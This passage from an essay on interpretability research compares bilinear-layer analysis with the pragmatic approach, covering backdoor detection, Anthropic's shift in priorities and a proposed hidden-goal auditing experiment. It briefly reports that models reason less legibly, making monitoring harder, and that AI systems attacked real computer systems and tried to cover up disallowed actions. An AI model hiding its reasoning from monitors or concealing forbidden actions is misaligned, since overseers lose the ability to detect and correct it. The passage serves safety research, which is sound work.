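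Research on bilinear layers is open to the same criticism when it reports ranks, correlations and effective dimensions. The experiments that changed a classifier's answers with masks or detected a backdoor come closer to what Google DeepMind asks for, because they test whether the analysis is useful for something.

Redwood had come to similar conclusions. When its researchers listed problems that seemed to require looking inside a model, they often found an easier approach that did not involve detailed explanations. Greenblatt recalls that in their work on detecting backdoors, simple baselines beat the more complicated methods.

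#### Replies to the pragmatic view

Some critics reply that important science rarely begins with a plan for its use. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and a requirement to show results within ten years might have stopped them. Defenders of the pragmatic view answer that nearly all progress comes from small steps, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody understands intelligence from first principles.

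In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh wants researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result, and warns that a tool that translates a model's internal state into words can describe thoughts the model never had. Interaction matrices avoid this risk because they come directly from the weights. However, people choose the labels for the eigenvectors, so those labels still need testing.

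#### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to be the leading example of the ambitious approach. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

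One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey notes that people investigating such incidents often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

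In the short term, these reasons favour tools for existing models, because analysing a bilinear model cannot explain what a different model did. In the longer term, they also strengthen the case for readable weights, because when a model writes down less of its reasoning, more of it happens inside the computation its weights define.

The disagreement is partly about where one more researcher would be most useful. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not ask anyone to stop pursuing it. In January 2026, a supporter of bilinear and similar networks estimated that only four or five people were working on them full time.

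These researchers could also adopt the pragmatic standard. Google DeepMind praises an experiment in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to discover it. One could repeat this experiment with a bilinear model and an ordinary model of equal ability, giving the investigators only the weights. If they found the goal more often in the bilinear model, that would be direct evidence that exact access helps people understand a model.
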